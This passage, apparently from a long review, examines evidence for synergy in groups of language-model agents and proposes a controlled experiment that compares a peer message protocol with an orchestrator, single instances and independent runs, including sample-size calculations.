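Riedl concludes that groups of language models can have synergy under all three prompts, but that only the theory-of-mind prompt turns them into coordinated groups. The third row is the best evidence that coordination depends on this prompt. The guesses of three agents helped predict where the group would go next under the theory-of-mind prompt, but not under the other two. Riedl describes this as a change from a chaotic state to a stable one.

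But under the theory-of-mind prompt, three agents predicted the group's error no better than the best pair among them, so the stability did not come from three-way synergy. Riedl attributes this to the agents all adjusting to the same public signal, which steadied the group but made much of its members' information redundant.

The evidence for synergy itself is less secure. The last two rows of the table cover the same games and the same kind of synergy, but show opposite results for which prompts produce it. Riedl prefers the comparison with independent searchers because it removes patterns that need no coordination, and only the theory-of-mind groups show synergy by that comparison. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance, so the test could seldom identify synergy in any particular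 group. The combined result was still highly significant, which can happen if many groups lean slightly in the same direction.

The findings on roles are clearer. Riedl tested whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others, and whether they changed their guesses at different rates. More groups had such differences with personas than without, and more still with the theory-of-mind prompt. Riedl attributes the differences in the plain groups to random draws and drift, while personas produced lasting preferences. Which personas a group had and how varied they were made no detectable difference. An arbitrary label may therefore be enough to make copies diverge, although the theory-of-mind prompt also explicitly told them to complement one another.

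Groups also did better when their members' choices were more random. In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of 3 to 15 agents, Riedl varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50 per cent, while each additional agent reduced them by about 8 per cent.

The success rates of the three main conditions did not differ significantly, so the prompt that produced the most stable and differentiated groups of GPT-4.1 did not measurably help them win. However, Riedl found that while neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success alone, the combination did (*p* = 0.014). An analysis of whether the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by raising synergy fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.053). Both analyses corrected for the 23 per cent of games that ended before round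 ten.

Other models responded differently. With 100 groups per condition, groups of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash agents won 60 per cent of games with the plain prompt, 75 per cent with personas and 71 per cent with the theory-of-mind prompt. For Qwen3 the figures were 51, 71 and 58 per cent. Personas seem to have helped both models, but asking agents to think about the others brought no further gain. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles because 8 had been too low and 9 too high, without accepting that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

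The experiment shows that copies can develop coordinated behaviour without a message protocol. Shared training and a shared signal can be enough, as with the silent agreement between copies on multiple-choice questions. Finding synergy in a group that uses Xu's protocol would therefore not show that the protocol caused it.

Synergy also does not show that a group is better than one agent, and Riedl states that the experiment does not test this. One agent that chose the whole sum itself could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The game is difficult only because ten agents have to share the choice. If one instance imitated all ten in turn, as the simulation proposition allows, its record would contain as much synergy as theirs.

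### The missing equation

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to support any claim that an AI system is more than the sum of its parts with an information decomposition. They call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They apply this criterion to the components inside a model, to groups of agents and to people working with AI. A system can fail to meet the criterion, which makes it more useful than a phrase such as "collective intelligence" that can describe almost any successful team.

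The decomposition has three equations but four unknown parts, so researchers have to add a definition of one part, usually redundancy, and they disagree about which definition to use. The equations alone are enough to solve the staircase light and copied bits examples, but not AND, a relation in which the outcome is 1 only when both of two fair bits are 1.

In that case, each bit alone gives 0.311 bits of information about the outcome, and both together give 0.811. One common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which makes 0.311 bits redundant and leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. But one could argue that two independent coin tosses share nothing, so redundancy should be zero. The synergy would then be only 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits.

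Riedl and Rosas work through a third option, which defines synergy directly, as the most that someone could reveal about the outcome while keeping each bit completely secret. Here, someone could announce whether the two bits are equal. If they differ, the outcome must be 0, and if they are equal, it could be either 0 or 1. The announcement gives 0.311 bits of information about the outcome without revealing the value of either bit. The two coins therefore have 0.5, 0.311 or 0.189 bits of synergy, depending on the definition.

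Riedl and Rosas accept that researchers want some incompatible properties from a definition, and that no definition is best for every purpose. They recommend choosing one on theoretical grounds and reporting a second that could give a different result. They also want researchers to state what they count as parts, which outcome they use and how far ahead they predict, and to check their software on cases with known answers.

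Even specialists can misjudge the effect of a definition. Riedl's main analysis used one measure of redundancy and checked it against the "smaller amount" definition. Riedl describes the latter as cautious about synergy because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But the three equations imply

synergistic = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + redundant

so for the same data, a higher estimate of redundancy raises the estimate of synergy by the same amount. The check is still useful, because Riedl applied the same definition to the shuffled data, but the definition does not make it stricter.

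Some researchers may prefer a simpler measure such as *O-information*, which gives the balance between redundancy and synergy as a single number and is much easier to compute for large groups. Riedl and Rosas answer that a group with a lot of both redundancy and synergy can get the same score as a group with neither. They don't propose to replace simpler measures, and regard the decomposition partly as a vocabulary for interpreting them.

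A more basic limitation is the criterion's low bar. The staircase light has a full bit of synergy, but nobody would call it intelligent. Riedl and Rosas warn that a pattern in a system's behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it, and that observed synergy doesn't show what an intervention would do.

### Reading the work record

Information measures need many repeated observations with simple values, so they are hard to apply to a compiler or a hospital report. Another approach is to trace individual contributions through the record of the work.

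*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in an online role-playing game with 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents. The agents have different skills and coordinate by chat. In one task, a lumberjack passes logs to a woodworker and a wizard so that the team can craft a magic staff. A language model works backwards from the action that completed the task and marks each earlier action that helped make a later contribution possible. *Causal collaboration effectiveness* is the share of all actions that contributed. In the staff task, 12 of 27 actions did, or 44.4 per cent.

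The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52 per cent of the tasks and had an average effectiveness of 0.320. Failed tasks count as zero in that average, however useful some of their actions were, but Shu and colleagues infer from it that less than a third of the model's actions contributed to success. In successful tasks, average effectiveness was 0.609, so most of the apparent waste comes from failed tasks, which the completion rate already counts. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer tasks (45 per cent) but was slightly more effective in those it completed (0.653).

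The judgements behind the measure are fairly consistent. A human annotator agreed with the judging model on 69 of 84 actions, and three different judging models ranked the four main players in the same order. But the measure detects wasted effort, not what a group adds, since a single agent that completed a task without an unnecessary step would score 1.

AgentWorld also compares teams directly with a single agent. One agent with every role and item completed 28.6 per cent of the tasks, and teams that could not communicate completed 22.9 per cent. These figures seem to come from a subset of 35 tasks, on which ordinary teams scored 54.3 per cent. When one agent could see all messages and coordinate the team, teams scored 60 per cent. Communication clearly helped these teams, and a well-informed coordinator may have helped a little more. The comparison with the single agent is less fair because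 every agent acts once per round, which gives teams more actions. The single agent took about 28 actions per task, while a team of at least three that played for 26 rounds took at least 78.

*MASTraceBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tracks proposed solutions instead of actions. It scores each agent's first proposal, its last proposal and the group's final answer. Suppose a group has to guide three robots to their destinations and its final plan succeeds for two. That result alone doesn't show whether the group improved on first proposals that each succeeded for only one robot, or lost a first proposal that succeeded for all three.

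In tests with three copies of Qwen3-32B, debate mostly spread good answers that already existed and seldom improved on the best first proposal. On an evidence-ordering task, the debated answer was better than the best first proposal in 4.4 per cent of cases and worse in 39.8 per cent. Agents with weaker first proposals improved 54.9 per cent of the time, but those with the best ones got worse 20.3 per cent of the time.

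The best first proposal is a hard standard to beat because the scorer selects it afterwards, knowing the correct solution. Debate still scored 3.9 points higher than a single agent on the same task. Li and colleagues also call this difference "collaboration gain", but they don't match budgets as Fan and colleagues require. On the robot task, where they report token use, debate gained 7.7 points over the single agent with 5.1 times as many tokens. Choosing the most consistent of several independent answers gained 3.3 points with 3.0 times as many tokens.

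A result from Li and colleagues bears on Xu's idea that a receiver should be able to accept one part of a message and refuse another. They suspected that agents damage good proposals because they exchange them whole, errors included. They had the agents break proposals into separate claims and endorse or challenge each one. The final answer was then written from the claims with the most support. This method had the largest gain on five of the six tasks. Without the mutual evaluation, it did worse on all six, and on the robot task the gain fell from 9.1 to 4.9 points.

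This is better evidence for partial acceptance than anything from Xu's sprint, though for a different mechanism. The agents judged the meaning of claims instead of comparing vectors with their memories, and a central step combined the results. The evaluation also raised the computation used on the robot task from 5.7 to 8.5 times that of a single agent, so some of the benefit may come from this increase.

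A record can also show that a group barely functions as one. In *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), language models traded shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money for 30 days. In the team version, a manager could consult four specialists, in market data, news, analysis and criticism, which all ran on the same model as the manager. A separate agent carried out the trades. The measure of *role diversity* increases with the number of specialists the manager consults, and falls if one of them receives more than 80 per cent of the requests. It is zero when the manager consults only one.

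OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.012 out of 1. Its manager had to consult the market specialist in every round and almost never consulted anyone else. On a second measure, of how well the manager combined evidence from different agents, it scored 0.518. A manager gets 0.5 on this measure just for consulting and citing a single specialist.

Yet this team earned 5.90 per cent over the month, compared with 3.45 per cent for a single GPT-5.4 agent. Qwen3-Max consulted a wider range of specialists, with a role diversity of 0.282, but its team earned 4.39 percentage points less than its single agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 had both the highest diversity (0.760) and the largest gain over a single agent (3.72 points). With one month of trading and four models, luck could explain much of these differences. There was hardly any exchange among specialists in GPT-5.4's team, so that exchange cannot explain much of its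 higher return, which might also come from separating planning from trading or from the required consultation.

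## Experiments that would show the difference

Nobody seems to have compared the Mesh Memory Protocol with an orchestrator on the same tasks. The following proposal would do so in one controlled experiment, with the same model, tools, tasks and token budget in every condition:

1. One instance works alone with all the files and the whole budget.
2. Three independent instances each get all the files and a third of the budget, and a program takes their most common answer.
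3. A person routes text between three windows, choosing what to paste where but adding nothing.
4. A model orchestrator collects the sessions' messages in a shared memory and sends each session what suits its role.
5. Three peers write to each other in free text and keep their own notes.
6. Three peers use the full protocol.
7. Three peers use the full protocol, but the software replaces their messages with messages from another run.

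In conditions 3 to 7, each session starts with its own share of the files. The comparisons then isolate the following:

| Comparison | What a difference would be due to |
|---|---|
| One instance and independent instances | one long attempt instead of several short ones |
| Independent instances and free-text peers | the exchange of messages, if every session has all the files |
| Person and model orchestrator | human judgement about what to pass on |
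| Model orchestrator and free-text peers | central routing instead of direct contact |
| Free-text peers and full protocol | the protocol's fields, admission test, lineage and remixes together |
| **Model orchestrator and full protocol** | **where and how the system decides what each session accepts** |
| Full protocol and swapped messages | the content of the messages |

### Why independent instances belong in the design

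Psychologists faced a similar problem with brainstorming. In 1957 Alex Osborn claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this a year later by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They combined the ideas of four people who had worked alone (a *nominal group*), counted duplicates once, and compared the total with those of the real groups.

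Suppose four people working alone list 34 ideas between them, 12 of which are repeats. A real group of four has to produce more than 22 different ideas to show that talking helped, even if no individual had more than ten. In the 1958 experiment, the nominal groups, which pooled the ideas of people working alone, produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

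Diehl and Stroebe attributed most of the loss in brainstorming groups to the rule that only one person speaks at a time. Sessions that write simultaneously don't have this problem, so the human result doesn't predict that they will do worse than sessions working separately. The pooled ideas of separate sessions are still the right baseline. For a task with a single answer, the baseline is a vote among the separate sessions.

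### Making the orchestrator a fair opponent

The comparison between the protocol and the model orchestrator matters most, because Xu's distinction depends on it. For a fair comparison, the orchestrated sessions need notes and instructions as good as those in the protocol sessions, so they should have the same role prompts, write the same seven fields and save summaries of their own work.

The orchestrator would still differ from the protocol in two ways. It relies on a model's judgement instead of a drift calculation, and it decides centrally instead of leaving the decision to each receiver. To separate the effects of these differences, experimenters can add a central program that runs the protocol's drift calculation on copies of every session's memory. If the earlier argument about a well-informed orchestrator is correct, this program will make the same decisions as the receivers. They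 can check this in a few runs by giving both systems the same messages and comparing each decision. If the decisions match, any advantage the protocol has over the model orchestrator would come from the calculation and not from where it runs.

Where coordination happens should matter when a process fails, so in half of the runs the software could stop one randomly chosen process for a fixed time. With three workers and an orchestrator, this would stop the orchestrator in about a quarter of those runs. The choice is random because always stopping the orchestrator would exaggerate the weakness of a central system, and never stopping it would hide that weakness.

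### Messages from another run

Condition 7 applies the earlier test of whether message content matters. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) uses a similar method for models that exchange internal states instead of words. It compares the real message with no message, a message of similar length from another example, and one the receiver generated itself. The last comparison shows whether a separate agent adds anything the receiver could not have supplied.

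For the protocol, the replacement message should come from a task of the same type with different facts. A message on an unrelated subject would usually fail the admission test, leaving the condition without messages. The software also has to rewrite the lineage keys to fit the new run.

A second kind of swap would replace live messages with messages from another run of the *same* task. These contain the right facts but don't respond to anything the receiver has said. If they work as well as live messages, the sessions need to receive facts but don't need to converse.

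Swapped messages are an imperfect placebo. In every set of questions in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), a message from another question changed fewer of the receiver's answers than the real message did. *LatBridge* (2026) found that a completely mismatched message and no message can have different effects. It is therefore useful to add a version without messages, at least in a pilot.

### Removing one part at a time

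If the full protocol does better than free text, the next step is to find out which part is responsible. *MemDelta* (2026), a study of memory systems for agents, varies one factor at a time and keeps the model, questions and history fixed. The same principle gives three reduced versions of the protocol:

- **No lineage.** The software removes the lists of parents and ancestors from every message.
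- **No field-by-field admission.** The receiver computes a single vector and a single drift for the whole message.
- **Filtering on retrieval.** Each session stores every message and applies its role weights only when it searches its memory. The amount of text it may retrieve stays the same.

The experiments should compare each version with the full protocol on tasks where the missing part ought to matter. Removing lineage, for example, would make little difference on a task where no claim ever returns to its author.

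### Facts split between members

In a *hidden-profile* task, a group has enough facts to find the best option, but each member's share makes a worse one look better. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, used groups of four students who had to choose between three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate's full profile contained 16 items. In one condition, the items were distributed as follows:

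| Candidate | Full profile: positive, neutral, negative | Each member's share: positive, neutral, negative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4 |
| B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 5, 1 |
| C | 4, 8, 4 | 1, 8, 1 |

Each group member saw all four weaknesses of candidate A, the best candidate, but only two of A's eight strengths. The members could have recovered all eight strengths by pooling their information, but the groups tended to choose the candidate that most members had preferred at the start. When everyone had the full profiles, groups chose A 83 per cent of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

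Stasser and Titus explain the failure partly by the odds that anyone mentions a fact. If each member independently mentions a known fact with probability 0.3, a fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, while a fact known to only one comes up with probability 0.3. Members also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports a later experiment in which decision quality depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed. The logs should therefore record when each private fact first appears in a message.

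*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. The facts they share count against North Hill, where a mudslide blocks the walking trails and the school lacks privacy. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, another that a dam upstream will release water in a minute, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The agents can rule out the bridge and the tunnel only by combining these facts, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

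Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1 per cent after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. The groups mostly did not mention the decisive facts. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 3.7 per cent in ordinary discussion and 92.6 per cent when the software made every agent disclose everything in its first message.

A simple discussion format also helped. Over two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 80.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 72.7 per cent, without any admission test or lineage.

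The result complicates a test of Xu's protocol, in which sessions also use the "issue" field to record risks and open questions. The protocol might do better than free text only because its fields prompt sessions to write down what they would otherwise leave out. The experiment therefore needs a fourth reduced version, in which peers fill in the seven fields and read every message but have no admission test, lineage or remixes. Only an advantage over this version would be evidence for the rest of the protocol.

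The admission test could even do harm here, because the decisive facts are new to every receiver. But discarding repetitions might keep shared facts from dominating the discussion. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

Researchers who reuse HiddenBench should screen the tasks again. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept those 57 because GPT-4.1 agents solved them at least 80 per cent of the time when given all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time when each agent had only its own share. The tasks may be easier for a newer model, or may have been in its training data.

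### Restarts, echoes and long histories

For the restart task, the software clears the context windows of randomly chosen sessions at a point fixed in advance. In some runs, the single instance and the orchestrator must restart too. Every condition gets permanent storage, so that the protocol doesn't do better just because the other conditions lack it. In half of the runs, other sessions may not brief a restarted session. The experimenters count how many settled decisions the restarted session reopens or contradicts, and how many tokens it uses before its first useful contribution.

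The echo task needs one case in which a returning claim is worthless as evidence and a matching case in which it is real evidence. Suppose the correct waiting time is equally likely to be 41 or 47 days. The first session has a source that is right 70 per cent of the time and gives 41. A second session has a source that is right 80 per cent of the time and gives 47. The first source gives odds of 7 to 3 for 41 and the second gives odds of 4 to 1 for 47, so 47 is the better choice.

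The first session now receives a message that also gives 41. If the message only repeats its own claim, the better choice is still 47. If it comes from a further independent source that is right 70 per cent of the time, the combined odds for 41 are

(7 ÷ 3)² ≈ 5.4

which is more than 4, so 41 becomes the better choice. A system that counts every message as new evidence fails the first case, and one that drops everything familiar fails the second. The published protocol's redundancy test puts it at risk of failing the second.

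Models react to who appears to be speaking. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how much messages reduced an agent's tendency to switch strategies between rounds of a game. Switching fell by 13.1 percentage points when the agent's own text was presented as its partner's, but by only 4.4 points when the partner's text was presented as the agent's own. An echo may therefore strengthen a position even though it contains nothing new. To find the cause of such an effect, experimenters could use the message types in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026), which include facts and reasoning without an answer, and an answer without the facts.

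The long-history task would require less text if every session were limited to a small context window. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, for example, histories could be half, one, two and four times that length. Xu leaves open when the protocol becomes necessary, and testing these lengths would show whether its advantage begins at a particular one.

Half of the questions should depend on facts that looked relevant when they arrived, and half on facts whose relevance became clear only later. Filtering before storage should help with the first half, and filtering on retrieval with the second.

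### What the hypotheses predict

The experiment should distinguish between three hypotheses. The first is that the protocol improves results beyond what ordinary communication achieves. The second is that any competent exchange of messages works equally well. The third is that only the amount of computation matters, so one instance with all the files and the same budget does as well as any group.

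| Test | Protocol adds something | Any exchange suffices | Only computation matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split facts | protocol beats the orchestrator and peers who only fill in the fields | protocol, orchestrator and free text do equally well | one instance with all the facts matches or beats every group |
| Forced restarts | protocol sessions lose the least work | all groups with good notes recover equally well | one instance with good notes recovers equally well |
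| Returned false claim | protocol is misled least, and removing lineage removes the advantage | removing lineage makes no difference | groups judge no better than one instance that sees all the sources |
| History longer than a window | protocol's advantage grows with length | groups stay level at every length | one instance that restarts from its own summaries keeps up |
| Swapped messages, all sessions with all files | success falls | success falls | success stays the same |

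The third hypothesis can't be literally true when the facts are split among sessions, because no session can learn what is in another session's file through computation alone. It still usefully predicts that pooling the files is better than pooling the conclusions. HiddenBench's results already suggest this for ordinary discussion.

Different hypotheses can also be true for different tasks. The protocol might help with restarts but not with split facts, and an average over all four tasks would hide both results.

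### Budgets, logs and graders

A single token account for the whole group prevents it from exceeding its budget. In the customer-service study by Yang and Shi, each call could write only as many tokens as remained in the account, counting hidden reasoning and messages between agents. If a group has used 46,000 tokens of a 50,000-token budget, the next call can write at most 4,000. The experimenters should report separately how many tokens the sessions read and how many they write.

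Tran and Kiela considered the token counts reported by a provider too unreliable for such comparisons, so they matched the requested limits instead. Experimenters could count every token by running an open-weight model on their own computers. They should also put equal effort into tuning each condition. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) chose the main comparison in advance and tuned the single agent on separate practice cases until its token use was within 10 per cent of the team's. Here, Xu could configure the protocol and a sceptic could configure the orchestrator, with equal time for both.

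The main outcome should be whether the final answer is correct, as checked by a program against a known answer key. Tokens, elapsed time and human minutes are separate outcomes. If 75 per cent of answers are correct when a person routes messages for 20 minutes, and 70 per cent when peers work unattended, the better arrangement depends on what the person's time is worth. The person should not know the hypotheses, and the software should record what the person read, pasted and left out.

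The logs should also record everything that enters each context window and when it enters. For the protocol, they should include the drifts, the admission decision and the text the receiver stored. Otherwise researchers could not tell whether a session rejected a fact, never opened the message, or read the fact and ignored it.

People will have to grade written reports that have no answer key. They should see only the final text, in random order, with traces of the arrangement, such as the seven field names, removed. The graders should also guess which condition produced each report, because guesses much better than chance would show that the blinding had failed.

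### How many runs

Suppose that the protocol really succeeds in 70 per cent of runs and the orchestrator in 60 per cent. A test at the 5 per cent level accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. With 80 per cent power, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting this one. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40))² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 356

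The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen significance level and power. The 0.65 is the average of the two success rates, and the 0.10 is the difference between them. Detecting half that difference would require about four times as many runs.

The runs have to be independent, and messages within a run are not. If the checker misreads a table at the start, 40 later messages may all contain the wrong figure, but they are evidence of only one mistake. The usual correction divides the number of observations by

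1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of observations per run and ρ the correlation between them. With 20 scored claims per run and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7. A study with 18 runs would have 360 claims, apparently enough, but they would be worth only about 54 independent ones.

Repeated runs on one task raise the same problem, because a task that is easy in one run tends to be easy in the next. The best design runs each of 356 different tasks once in every condition. Comparing results task by task may then reduce the number needed. If only the protocol succeeded on 18 per cent of tasks and only the orchestrator succeeded on another 8 per cent, about 202 tasks would be enough. Researchers who have to reuse tasks can keep all the results for each task together in the analysis, as *LatBridge* did.

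The full experiment, with seven conditions and four reduced versions, would need 3,916 runs for each type of task, or 15,664 for all four types. At 20 minutes per run, the human condition alone would take about 119 hours for one type. A first experiment of 712 runs could compare just the orchestrator and the protocol on long histories with restarts, where Xu's case is strongest.

It takes more data to show that two arrangements are equally good than to show that one is better. A result that isn't statistically significant may mean only that the study was too small. If both arrangements succeed 65 per cent of the time, it would take about 390 runs in each condition to establish, with 80 per cent power, that they differ by less than 10 percentage points. For a margin of 5 points, it would take about 1,559.

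### What researchers have already tried

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the central comparison. It is the journal version of the five-way comparison described earlier and covers 260 configurations, but not Xu's protocol or a human router. Yang and Shi also point out that its budgets were matched only on average, apparently without a limit on each run.

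*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared isolated agents, teams with a leader and teams of peers on simulated household tasks, dividing the same total number of steps among the members. Removing communication lowered success, particularly when agents had to hand objects to each other. For most models, pairs did best with a leader, but peers became more competitive as teams grew. An experiment with three sessions might therefore favour the orchestrator, so it would be worth running a second with six or more.

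In *SwarmBench* (2026), an orchestrator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 beat a single agent with the same average cost on three of four tasks. The researchers suggest that the orchestrator could use the complementary abilities of different helper models, so the result doesn't directly apply to copies of one model.

Xu proposed two comparisons in the April paper, and the June papers report neither. One would run the same task with and without the optional message body. The other would compare the protocol with other frameworks on matched tasks, possibly using Gaia2.

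Gaia2 (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 800 scenarios in a simulated smartphone with email, calendar, shopping and other apps. In one, an agent has to arrange to view a property and update the calendar if a friend suggests another time. Several features suit the experiment. Events happen while an agent is thinking, so slow coordination is a disadvantage. Each simulated user has between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens of data. A program checks every action that changes something, and it agreed with human labels in 98 per cent of 450 test cases.

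The part of Gaia2 named after the Agent2Agent protocol uses orchestrated parallelism, so it doesn't test peers, despite its name. A main agent loses access to some apps and has to send requests to helpers, which carry out a subtask and report back. In the standard tests, these helpers run on the same model as the main agent. Running Xu's software inside this setup would not make the helpers peers.

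To adapt Gaia2, researchers would have to give each peer its own apps and let the peers start conversations. They would also need to add restarts, because Gaia2 currently counts a run as a failure if an agent exceeds its context window. The 800 scenarios can supply 356 different tasks, but they share ten simulated users, so the analysis should allow for similarities between tasks with the same user. The smaller set of 160 scenarios is not enough, even if each is run three times. GPT-5 scored highest in the original tests, at 42 per cent, but newer models may solve so many scenarios that there is little room left for a difference. Researchers could check this with a pilot.

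AgentWorld, the role-playing game described earlier, is closer to what the peer conditions need. Its agents have private information and work for 25 to 55 rounds, and Shu and colleagues wrote a program to check each task. But it has only 100 original tasks and 100 variants, and no restarts. A sensible design would combine new hidden-profile tasks for the split facts, an adapted Gaia2 for long histories and restarts, and purpose-built cases for echoes.

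### Results that would count against each side

Xu's position would be weaker if a large enough study showed that the orchestrator stayed within 5 points of the protocol on long histories with restarts. It would be weaker still if peers who only filled in the seven fields did equally well. Supporters could reply that three sessions are too few or the histories too short, but they would then have to say at what number of sessions or length of history they expect a difference. If the protocol did better only in runs where the orchestrator had stopped, the result would show that it tolerates faults better, which is useful but doesn't make the group more intelligent.

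Sceptics would have to revise their view if the protocol beat both the orchestrator and well-equipped free-text peers by about 10 points, and lost that advantage when its messages were replaced with ones from another run. On Xu's account, removing lineage should then hurt performance where echoes occur, and removing early filtering should hurt it where histories are long. If the protocol did better but none of the removals made a difference, the most likely explanation would be better prompts or more careful tuning.

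A win for the single instance would count against both sides on tasks where someone can put all the files in one place. It wouldn't settle the case of the hospital and the insurer, which can't pool their records. An experiment for that case would have to drop the single instance and the shared memory, and compare the protocol with an orchestrator that sees only what each party agrees to send.
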